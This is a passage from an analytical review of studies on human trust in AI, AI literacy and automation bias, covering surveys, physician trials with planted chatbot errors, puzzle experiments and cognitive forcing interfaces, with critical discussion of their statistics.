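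Trust and competence were each measured with a single question. Trust ran from 1 (no) to 4 (yes), and the typical answer was 2 ("rather no"). Competence ran from 0 (had not heard of suitable AI tools) through 3 (used them for simple tasks) to 6 (improved them or integrated them into other systems). Most of this scale measures how deeply someone uses AI, so a civil servant who carefully picks a chatbot for every task can score 4 without knowing how it works or why it makes mistakes.

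*User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 11,259 people in Europe, Africa, Asia, the Americas and Australia. All of them used some kind of smart technology every day, though for some this may have been a robot vacuum cleaner or a smart watch. The researchers measured AI self-efficacy, which is people's confidence that they can understand and learn to use new AI technologies. In nine of the twelve countries, people with higher AI self-efficacy trusted AI more, with coefficients ranging from 0.07 in Portugal and the United States to 0.20 in Brazil.

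People with higher self-efficacy trusted AI slightly more. An increase of one standard deviation in self-efficacy went with 0.12 more points of trust on a seven-point scale in the United States, and about a third of a point in Brazil. A separate measure of whether new technologies made people feel competent or insecure about their abilities predicted trust in AI only in South Africa, and weakly.

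The three exceptions for self-efficacy were Finland, Ireland and Japan. Some of the apparent difference between countries comes from sample size, so these exceptions don't establish that confidence works differently there. Ireland's coefficient was 0.10, higher than Portugal's 0.07, but the Irish analysis had 340 people and the Portuguese one had 1,312. The smaller sample made the Irish estimate too imprecise to be statistically significant.

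Self-efficacy predicted trust in the companies that develop AI in only three countries, and trust in social media companies in none. People who feel able to handle a technology evidently don't have the same confidence in the companies that sell it. This matters when interpreting surveys that ask about "trust in AI" without specifying whether they mean the technology or the companies.

### Trust and the habit of checking

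The surveys discussed so far cover who trusts AI. Others cover how people act on that trust, in particular whether they still examine its output.

The most detailed evidence comes from an online survey of 319 people who used generative AI at least once a week. They gave 936 usable examples of how they used it at work, and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. For each task, they rated on a five-point scale how confident they were in the AI, in their own ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to evaluate its output.

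Each additional point of confidence in the AI halved the odds that a person reported thinking critically. Someone with a 60% chance of reporting it would have a 43% chance if she were one point more confident in the AI and nothing else changed. One more point of confidence in oneself raised the odds by about 30%, and one more point of confidence in evaluating the output raised them by about 36%. People who generally reflect on their work were also more likely to report critical thinking.

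The same people also filled in a general questionnaire on trust in generative AI. Their scores had no relation to whether they reported thinking critically, once the statistical model accounted for their confidence in each task. People may trust AI in general and still scrutinise it when it drafts a letter to a client. A study that measures only general trust could miss this.

Participants described many ways of checking AI output. A nurse compared a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics with her hospital's guidelines, and a pharmacist double-checked a document because an error might have led to her suspension. But the survey recorded whether people believed they had thought critically, so someone who read a fluent, false paragraph attentively and found nothing wrong would also say yes. The survey also cannot show whether confidence in the AI reduced checking or whether people who seldom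 check never discover reasons to be less confident.

Repeated surveys of the same people help with the order of events. Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, surveyed US employees from various industries three times. They distinguished three forms of trust. Researchers usually describe calculative trust as a judgement that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, cognitive trust as a belief that the other party is competent and reliable, and affective trust as an emotional bond. In simplified form, the part of their model that links the first two is:

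$$\text{cognitive trust}_{t+1} = a \times \text{cognitive trust}_t + b \times \text{calculative trust}_t + \text{error}$$

Yamamoto and colleagues found that employees with more calculative trust in one survey had more cognitive trust in the next than expected from their earlier cognitive trust. Cognitive trust led to affective trust in the same way. The influence also ran in reverse, from affective to cognitive trust and from cognitive to calculative trust.

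Calculative trust also predicted critical thinking about AI, while cognitive and affective trust did not. This makes sense if weighing benefits against risks keeps people aware of the risks. It also agrees with Sperber and colleagues' argument that trust and vigilance can go together. An overall trust score would mix the form of trust that predicts critical thinking with two that don't. However, the design can't rule out a common cause, such as an employer introducing a useful tool together with a course on its dangers. It also tests whether trust leads to thinking, whereas Kopyto and colleagues are usually read as saying the reverse.

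Only one of these projects compares people's answers with how well they judge AI output. Lau and colleagues, who developed the scale of critical thinking in AI use, found that scores on it had almost no stable relation to attitudes towards AI. Among 376 people, those with higher scores had slightly less positive attitudes (a correlation of −0.13). In the next sample, of 290 people, the correlation was +0.14 and not statistically significant. People who say they check AI output carefully are thus not clearly for or against AI, though those in the second sample used it more often.

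In the fact-checking task, 191 people judged 12 statements in a chatbot window, six true and six false. Some statements came with a link to relevant evidence, while others had a broken link, an irrelevant one or none. People who scored one point higher on the scale got about seven percentage points more answers right on average, which is less than one extra statement out of 12. Scores on the scale explained 6% of the variation in accuracy.

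The relation was strongest, at 8%, for statements with no usable link, where participants had to look elsewhere or rely on what they knew. The questions about verification alone explained almost as much (7.6%), so the result probably doesn't depend on the questions about ethics or technical curiosity. But "unsure" counted as a wrong answer, and people with high scores chose it less often when the evidence was missing, so some of their advantage may come from being more willing to give a definite answer. Participants also filled in the scale after the task, and having just looked up several statements may have led them to describe themselves as careful checkers.

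Even so, this is better evidence for the value of reasoning than any correlation with trust. Scores on the scale were modestly related to whether people could tell true statements from false ones, though they were barely related to whether people liked AI.

### Why the signs conflict

The table lists the four surveys that relate trust to something like competence. Their figures are not directly comparable because they come from different kinds of analysis.

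| Survey | Participants | Measure of competence | Relation to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohmoto and colleagues | 55 autism specialists in Japan | Years of experience and of professional education | Negative: −0.05 and −0.17 points per year |
| Högberg and colleagues | 47 breast radiologists in Sweden | Self-rated AI literacy | None detected: correlation of −0.11 |
| Lāma and Lastovska | 1,713 people in Latvia, mostly public employees | Self-rated depth of AI use | Positive: correlation of 0.36 |
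| Cvetkovic and colleagues | 11,259 technology users in 12 countries | Confidence in learning to use AI | Positive in nine countries: β of 0.07 to 0.20 |

None of the four studies tested what people knew about AI, and none related trust to a measure of reasoning or ethical competence, so they cannot confirm or refute the claim as Kopyto and colleagues put it. They do show that the answer changes easily depending on the question asked.

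One reason is that self-ratings reflect confidence as well as knowledge. Scores on Lau and colleagues' scale, on which people describe their own reasoning, explained less than 1% of the variation in scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and the slight relation was negative. The researchers argue that the test largely measures numeracy and general intelligence, and that many people have seen its questions before. In their sample, 83% got at least two of the four questions right. That is a reasonable defence of the scale, but it also means that a high score on it is no evidence of the kind of ability the test measures.

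Familiarity with AI is also different from understanding it. A person who uses a chatbot every day learns that it is convenient and usually right, but she may not learn how it fails, especially if she rarely checks its answers. Lāma and Lastovska's scale would record her growing use as growing competence. They also cite earlier research in which trust did not change steadily with knowledge. People with an advanced understanding of AI trusted it across more situations, while people with moderate familiarity were more sceptical, especially in high-stakes areas such as health care. Other work they cite describes an "informed skepticism" among highly knowledgeable users. If trust falls and then rises as knowledge grows, a single correlation can be positive, negative or zero depending on who is in the sample.

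Professionals and the public also answered different questions. The autism specialists rated one decision about one child, while most people in the large surveys rated AI in general or AI-generated information, with no particular answer in front of them. A specialist can compare the output with their own opinion and has more to lose if it is wrong. The link between education and trust also ran in opposite directions. In Latvia, people with a university education trusted AI-generated information slightly more than people with only general secondary schooling (2.40 against 2.22 on the four-point scale), whereas in Japan, specialists with longer professional education trusted the screening system less.

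Another problem arises when people report their competence and their trust in the same questionnaire. Both answers may partly reflect a general enthusiasm for technology, or a habit of ticking the higher boxes. Suppose that this common element accounts for a fifth of the variation in each answer and that the rest is unrelated. The two answers will still correlate:

$$r = \sqrt{0.2} \times \sqrt{0.2} = 0.2$$

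The common element would have to account for 36% of the variation in each answer to produce the Latvian correlation of 0.36 without any real link. That seems a lot, but a smaller common element could easily explain part of the correlation. Cvetkovic and colleagues controlled for positive attitudes towards AI, which should remove some of the general enthusiasm, and their coefficients are smaller. But if confidence makes people like AI, and liking it makes them trust it, this adjustment also removes some of the real effect of confidence on trust.

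Lau and colleagues asked people to write about the effects of AI on themselves and society. Participants rated the depth of their own reflection, and a language model graded the texts for depth. Scores on the critical-thinking scale explained 9% of the variation in participants' own ratings but only 3% in the model's grades. Errors in the grading may account for some of the difference, but it is also what one would expect if people who describe themselves favourably in one part of a questionnaire do so in the next.

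Finally, trust may produce competence instead of the reverse. A council employee who trusts AI will use it for more tasks, get better at it and move up Lāma and Lastovska's scale, while a colleague who distrusts it will stay near the bottom even if she has good reasons. Lāma and Lastovska also suggest that a positive feeling about AI may increase both trust and the wish to become more competent. Surveying everyone only once can't show which of these explanations is right.

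### What people can report about their own calibration

Rehman asked survey participants to choose an AI system they had used and rate whether their trust matched its performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. Those who trusted their system more also considered their trust better calibrated (β = 0.63), and those who considered their trust better calibrated relied on the system more (β = 0.60).

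Participants reported their own calibration, so these figures can't show that trusting AI more leads to better calibration. Someone who trusts a system too much doesn't realize it, and will report that her trust matches its performance just as sincerely as someone whose trust does. Rehman states that the study measured perceived calibration and could not establish whether anyone's reliance was appropriate. Participants also picked the systems themselves, so people who had given up on a bad one may well have chosen another to write about.

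Low trust among experts raises the same difficulty. Ohmoto and colleagues suggest that experienced specialists' scepticism may reflect "calibrated skepticism rooted in deeper clinical knowledge" as well as resistance to AI. The researchers had told participants that, in an earlier validation study, the system detected about 90% of the children with autism and raised no false alarms. The specialists' trust averaged 3.8 out of 7, which might be entirely sensible because the researchers had picked two cases that experts found hard. The same rating might seem too low for ordinary cases if the system performed as well on them as it did in the validation study.

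No one knows what level of accuracy a rating of 4 on a seven-point scale corresponds to. One specialist may give a 4 to a system she expects to be right 60% of the time, and another may give it to one she expects to be right 90% of the time. The researchers compared the specialists' verdicts with the system's and found that they agreed in 57 of 110 cases, about what one would expect from tossing a coin. They didn't report how often either was right, so nobody can say whether the experienced specialists were right to doubt the system.

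## Experiments on technical knowledge and AI training

The surveys mostly relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, and none could show whether anyone's trust was justified. In an experiment, researchers can teach people about AI, test what they already know, and decide in advance which of the AI's answers will be wrong.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, optionally, recommendations from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. The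 researchers chose 22 of the physicians at random and planted errors in the recommendations offered to them for three of the six cases. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the error group. Only three of the six cases in the error group contained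 errors, so these averages probably understate the errors' effect. If the other three cases were unaffected, scores fell by about 28 points in the cases with errors.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that even physicians with 20 hours of AI training are vulnerable to automation bias. But the trial can't show that training had no effect, because it included no untrained physicians. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more.

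The 14-point difference may not all reflect over-reliance, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without AI. A physician who spotted every planted error would still have had to diagnose those three cases by herself, while physicians in the other group had useful help with all six.

Another trial by the same group suggests how much that help may be worth. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians took AI training, and the researchers then gave a random half of them access to a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If physicians lost a benefit of that size on three cases out of six, their average would fall by:

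$$\frac{3 \times 27.5}{6} \approx 13.8 \text{ points}$$

That is almost exactly the loss in the trial with planted errors. The match may be a coincidence, since the two trials had different participants and very different average scores. Some of the physicians probably did adopt a wrong diagnosis. But there was no third group working without AI, so nobody can tell from the scores how much of the loss came from following bad advice and how much from having no good advice to follow.

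The 60-physician trial also suggests that trained physicians made too little use of good advice. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. Like reviewer B in the earlier example, they would have scored higher by submitting its answers unread. Some of the gap may come from poorer prompts or from physicians not consulting the model, rather than from rejecting right answers. The paper presents its results as evidence of a critical need for AI education, but here too everyone had taken the training, so untrained physicians might have gained just as much from the model. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also enrolled only AI-trained physicians.

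### What a short lesson changes

*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) was an early attempt to test the effect of training by comparing lay people who received it with lay people who didn't. According to Haritz and colleagues' summary, the lessons made participants more discerning rather than more trusting, so that they relied on models that performed well and withheld trust when the output was uncertain or flawed.

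Haritz and colleagues also cite the experiment as evidence that literacy tends to reduce trust in systems whose workings people can't see. That would be a different effect, because people who become more suspicious of every answer also reject more correct ones.

A school study shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, with practice in revising prompts and evaluating answers. Two days later, these pupils and others whose classes had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils didn't know that half of the prompts left out something important and were likely to produce a poor answer.

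| | Accepted good prompts | Accepted poor prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the workshop (76 pupils) | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 points |
| Did not attend (40 pupils) | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 points |

The pupils who had attended the workshop accepted fewer poor prompts. They also appear to have discriminated better between good and poor prompts, but the difference (22.9 against 12.5 points) was not statistically significant, so the workshop may simply have made them less willing to accept any suggestion. Their later behaviour is better evidence. After accepting a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, against 27.9% for the others, and their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct depended more on the quality of the prompt. Their final scores were also modestly higher.

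Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable instead of randomising pupils, and they had to exclude 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test session. If these tended to be weaker or less interested pupils, their absence would make the workshop look more effective. The workshop combined technical knowledge with practice in checking, so the benefit may have come mostly from the practice. Pupils' self-reported views on AI and self-rated metacognition did not reliably predict how they behaved.

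Short courses do not always help. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short-term AI literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

Even after a lecture on AI, some medical students diagnosed a case less accurately once they had used a chatbot. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, taught 185 second-year students about the capabilities and limitations of AI, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds but apparently not whether it had misled them. All the students attended the lecture, so the study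 can't show whether more of them would have got worse without it.

### Reliance that rises and then falls

Training studies usually last a few hours or days, whereas people's existing knowledge of AI varies much more widely. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used that variation in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

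Horowitz and Kahn expected something like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. They thought people with no background in AI would be wary of it, people with a little would rely on it too much, and people with a lot would rely on it appropriately. They measured background by familiarity (having heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming, and using applications that participants recognised as AI). The table gives the predicted chance that someone changed an answer after AI advice.

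| Measure of background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four rows rise and then fall, as the theory predicts. The last row comes from an equation in which $p$ is the chance of changing an answer, $B$ is the combined background score from 0 to 1, and $c$ stands for everything else in the model:

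$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c + 1.289B - 1.547B^2$$

Predicted reliance peaks at a score of $1.289/(2 \times 1.547)$, or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the participants scored below roughly 0.31, so for most people the equation predicts more reliance as background increases. The raw averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22. The fall at high scores is also less certain than it looks. The equation gives 16% only for a score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.9, where it gives about 19%, close to the figure for people with no background. On the quiz, only 25 of the 9,000 or so participants answered both questions correctly, so very few people scored high enough to test that part of the theory.

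A bigger limitation is that the curve measures reliance, not calibration, because Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The task was also so hard that even in the practice rounds, which had no time pressure, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep her first answer, so changing it may be sensible however little she knows about AI.

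Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did separate right advice from wrong. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets scored 0.53 on AI knowledge, against 0.27 for the comparison group. They were also less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the predicted chance of following it when it was wrong was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

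The difference in calibration may be even larger. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%, so cadets probably started with more right answers in the experimental rounds. If each group was as accurate in those rounds as in practice, the public abandoned about 35% of their right answers when the AI disagreed (18.2 out of 52) and cadets about 11% (8.3 out of 77). RSR, the share of right answers that people kept, would then be about 0.65 for the public and 0.89 for the cadets. These estimates are rough because the experimental rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds didn't.

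The paper reports no such difference for under-reliance, with cadets rejecting right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. But these are percentages of all rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of them. Taken literally, the figures mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. The number of rounds also suggests this. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the expected total is 1,560 rounds. The analysis has 1,592, too many for rounds in which the person and the AI agreed to have been excluded. The figures are therefore weak evidence about under-reliance in either group.

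It is also unclear whether the cadets resisted wrong advice because they knew more about AI. They had military training in making decisions, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public. The AI background score did not predict who followed wrong advice once the model controlled for cadet status, attitudes to AI and practice accuracy. This is weak evidence against an effect of technical knowledge, because the cadet variable absorbs much of the difference in knowledge between the groups, and the model tested only for a straight-line relation, so it could have missed one that rises and falls.

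Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), which Kahn and colleagues also take as a sign of good calibration. That reaction is sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so responding to it couldn't improve anyone's answers.

### Understanding versus familiarity

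Haritz and colleagues propose that more contact with AI sometimes goes with worse reliance on it because mere familiarity inflates people's trust, while understanding how a system works calibrates it. Someone who understands how training data shape a model can see an error as a predictable result of its design, whereas heavy use alone mostly teaches people that the model tends to work.

Haritz and colleagues apply the same idea to under-reliance. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen an algorithm make even one error were more likely to reject it. Haritz and colleagues think this happened because people had no mental model that could put the error in context. On this account, a doctor who knows that a diagnostic system was trained on few images of children would distrust its results for children but keep using it for adults.

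Haritz and colleagues describe the link between this argument and their own teaching method as theoretical, and they call for classroom tests. Few existing lessons would provide such a test. A review they cite covers 89 supervised-learning activities for schools, and in 69 of them pupils only used a model, without designing it or acting out its steps.

The aircraft experiment offers a rough test of the argument, because Horowitz and Kahn measured familiarity and knowledge separately. Reliance rises by ten points with familiarity and by only three with knowledge, which fits the argument. But reliance falls again among the most familiar participants, whereas Haritz and colleagues expect the heaviest users to over-rely. These may be different groups, since a person can be highly familiar with AI in Horowitz and Kahn's sense by reading about it in the news, without using it much.

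Haritz and colleagues also differ from Horowitz and Kahn in writing that users with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust. Horowitz and Kahn's theory predicts that people with moderate AI backgrounds are the most likely to over-rely on AI. Both could be right about the aircraft task if people in that group changed their answers mainly when the advice was right, but the published curve doesn't show whether they did.

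Deep technical understanding doesn't by itself produce calibrated trust, even in people who build models for a living. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists using tools that show how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Their general knowledge of machine learning didn't carry over to the particular tool. AI researchers have also let fabricated references into their own papers, although they should know that language models produce them.

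Knowing more about AI also does not always improve people's judgement of their own work. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026), people solved logic problems with AI assistance and estimated how well they had done. They overestimated their performance, and those with higher AI literacy judged it less accurately. This finding concerns metacognition, and someone who misjudges her total score can still choose sensibly which answers to accept. But a person who thinks she has done well has less reason to check her answers.

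Park and colleagues' recent study of how people choose among AI advisers adds little evidence on the effect of AI literacy. For an exploratory analysis, they divided participants by self-rated AI literacy into three bands of 38, 58 and 25 people, but the paper reports no results for the separate bands. In the smallest band, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about ±20 points. The lowest band included everyone who scored below 5 out of 7, so some of its members had rated themselves above the middle of the scale. The literacy questions also combined recognising AI technology, skill in using it and compliance with ethical principles. Participants were choosing advisers for personal dilemmas that had no right answer, so the study could not have measured calibration.

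### Separate effects on trust and calibration

The cadets' questionnaires show how technical knowledge could improve calibration without changing the overall level of trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average score for trust in AI was 0.61 and the public's was 0.59. But the two groups trusted AI for different things. Cadets were more likely than the public to see beneficial uses for AI, and also more likely to worry about its dangers. The public tended to agree that AI is more accurate than humans, by a margin of 26.6 points, while the cadets tended to disagree, by 6.9 points. Most of these differences would not show up in a correlation between knowledge and the total trust score.

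Other studies link technical knowledge to both higher and lower trust. Horowitz and Kahn found that, across the nine countries, people with more background in AI trusted it more. Haritz and colleagues cite a study of medical AI in which people with more general digital literacy trusted the system more, but people with more AI literacy trusted it less. Whether technical knowledge raises or lowers trust seems to depend on the kind of knowledge and the system.

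The evidence suggests that teaching people how AI fails and having them practise catching the failures modestly improves calibration. It doesn't show that technical knowledge is enough, or how much that knowledge contributes. To measure its contribution, researchers could randomly assign people to learn how models work, to practise checking without the technical explanation, or to do neither, and then give them all the same mixture of right and wrong answers. They would also need to provide more output than anyone could check in the time, so that participants had to choose what to check. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of more than 12 minutes for each case, so they had little need to make that choice.

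## Experiments on reasoning ability and willingness to think

The training studies mostly tried to change what people know about AI. Other experiments measure how well people reason, or how much they enjoy reasoning, and compare this with how they respond when an AI system gives them a wrong answer.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,372 participants. Everyone worked on seven puzzles of the bat-and-ball kind, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could also consult GPT-4o in a chat window as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each time with a short explanation. The model was wrong about half the time.

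### What wrong advice cost

In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory. The 121 who worked without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The 238 who could use an AI chat assistant got 71.0% right when the assistant had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They opened the chat for just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8%.

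Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender": adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator.

The 79.8% figure probably overstates how much thinking people gave up. The assistant's wrong answer was the one that intuition suggests, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Some participants may have worked out the wrong answer themselves and opened the chat to confirm it. They gave no answer before seeing the advice, so nobody can calculate their RAIR and RSR directly. The group averages allow a rough estimate, if we assume that right advice never spoiled a right answer and wrong advice never rescued a wrong one:

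$$\text{RSR} \approx \frac{31.5}{45.8} = 0.69 \qquad \text{RAIR} \approx \frac{71.0 - 45.8}{100 - 45.8} = 0.46$$

On this estimate, wrong advice led people to get wrong about three in ten of the puzzles they would have solved alone, and right advice corrected nearly half of their mistakes. These figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so reading the advice had a larger effect than they show.

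Even this unreliable assistant raised average accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%. If people had behaved the same way regardless of its error rate, it would have helped them as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy. People with access to the chat rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it.

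### Ability, willingness and trust

After the puzzles, participants filled in short questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The table gives odds ratios from Study 1. Each ratio is the factor by which the odds of an outcome change when a person's score is one standard deviation higher.

| Trait | Opening the chat | Following wrong advice, once opened | Solving a puzzle when the assistant had it wrong |
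|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 0.36 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 0.23 | 1.96 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.86 |

Someone with an 80% chance of following a wrong answer would have about a 93% chance if her trust were one standard deviation higher. If her fluid intelligence were one standard deviation higher instead, her chance would fall to 48%. For the same increase in need for cognition, the estimate is 75%, but its confidence interval runs from 59% to 86%, so it's unclear from Study 1 whether need for cognition makes any difference at this stage.

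People who enjoy thinking did better when the assistant was wrong, partly because they consulted it less. Fluid intelligence was more clearly related to rejecting a wrong answer after seeing it, as the error-catching model would predict if reasoning helps people detect errors.

When Shaw and Nave combined all three studies, need for cognition also mattered after people had opened the chat. Participants followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they received, rejected 19.7% and solved the puzzle, and rejected 7.1% but still got it wrong. Each additional standard deviation in need for cognition roughly halved the odds of following the assistant instead of solving the puzzle (an odds ratio of 0.46). The ratio was 0.37 for fluid intelligence and 4.36 for trust. Study 1 may have been too small to detect the effect of need for cognition.

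The correlations among the traits bear most directly on the claim by Kopyto and colleagues. In Study 1 they ranged only from −0.19 to 0.18, so trust shared less than 4% of its variation with either measure of reasoning. Trust and reasoning still each predicted who would make mistakes, and participants who reasoned well were much less likely to accept a wrong answer.

Short tests are imprecise, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. If only 70% of the variation in each score were real and the rest were measurement error, a correlation of 0.19 would correspond to a true one of about 0.27, which is still weak. Participants also rated their trust after the puzzles, which complicates the link between trust and errors. Those who noticed the assistant's mistakes may have lowered their ratings as a result, making low trust look more protective than it was. Shaw and Nave didn't measure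 technical knowledge or ethical competence, so their results can't show that trust follows reasoning and ethical judgement instead of technical knowledge.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Study 2, 485 people had access to the chat on all but one puzzle, and 228 of them, chosen at random, had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants, also chosen at random, earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The table shows how often people followed the assistant once they had opened the chat.

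| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

People under time pressure followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, though the change from the group with no time limit was not statistically significant. Time pressure also lowered accuracy on the puzzles, from 46.9% to 32.6% on the one puzzle without AI. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy fell by eight or nine percentage points whether the assistant was right or wrong.

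Trust again predicted following the assistant in Study 2, while fluid intelligence and need for cognition did not. The analysis combined right and wrong advice, so these null results may not contradict Study 1. Someone who reasons well should follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, and the two effects could cancel out.

With pay and feedback, people were much better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed right advice a little more and wrong advice much less, so they had not simply become suspicious of all advice. But they had also become better at the puzzles. On the puzzle without AI, they got 64.2% right, compared with 42.4% for the others. Applying the rough estimate from Study 1 to both groups gives an RSR of 0.71 with pay and feedback and 0.72 without, and a RAIR of 0.47 and 0.45. By this estimate, wrong advice spoiled about the same share of right answers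 in each group. Much of the improvement may have come from more people knowing the answer and therefore recognising wrong advice.

### Making people think before they accept advice

If careful thinking protects people, an interface that makes them think should help, and it might be most helpful to people who wouldn't otherwise think carefully. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

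Some participants saw the system's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had a "cognitive forcing function", a feature meant to make people think before they accept advice. They had to either choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to request it. When the system picked the wrong ingredient, participants found the right one 8% of the time with immediate advice, 27% with a forcing function and 49% with no AI. Across all the meals, though, the forcing functions made no significant difference to accuracy.

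Buçinca and colleagues then split participants at the median need-for-cognition score. The table shows what each half did when the system was wrong. The figures are adjusted averages, so the rows don't add up to exactly 100%.

| Need for cognition and design | Followed the wrong suggestion | Made a different mistake | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, immediate advice | 77% | 16% | 8% |
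| High, forcing function | 57% | 15% | 29% |
| Low, immediate advice | 50% | 38% | 9% |
| Low, forcing function | 37% | 39% | 26% |

With immediate advice, people high in need for cognition (those who enjoy thinking) followed wrong suggestions more often than people low in it (77% against 50%). This seems to contradict Shaw and Nave, but the two groups found the right ingredient about equally often. The low group made many more mistakes of their own, rejecting the system's wrong answer and then picking another wrong one. Measuring only how often people followed bad advice would have made the low group's judgement look better than the high group's.

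Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the forcing functions mainly benefited people high in need for cognition, so the feature could widen the gap between them and people low in it. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Over-reliance fell by 20 points in the high group and 13 in the low group, and only the first change was statistically significant. But the seven-point difference between them has a standard error of about 11, so chance could easily explain it. Success at finding the right ingredient rose by similar amounts, 21 and 17 points. The clearest sign of unequal benefit is accuracy on the complete decision, which also required finding the best replacement. It rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group.

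More recent work, such as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), has extended forcing functions to AI-assisted writing. The difference between people with high and low need for cognition still requires direct replication with a larger sample.

Trust and willingness to think were nearly unrelated here as well. Average trust was 3.70 out of 5 in the group more willing to think and 3.92 in the group less willing, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its wrong ingredient, but not significantly more likely to accept its right one.

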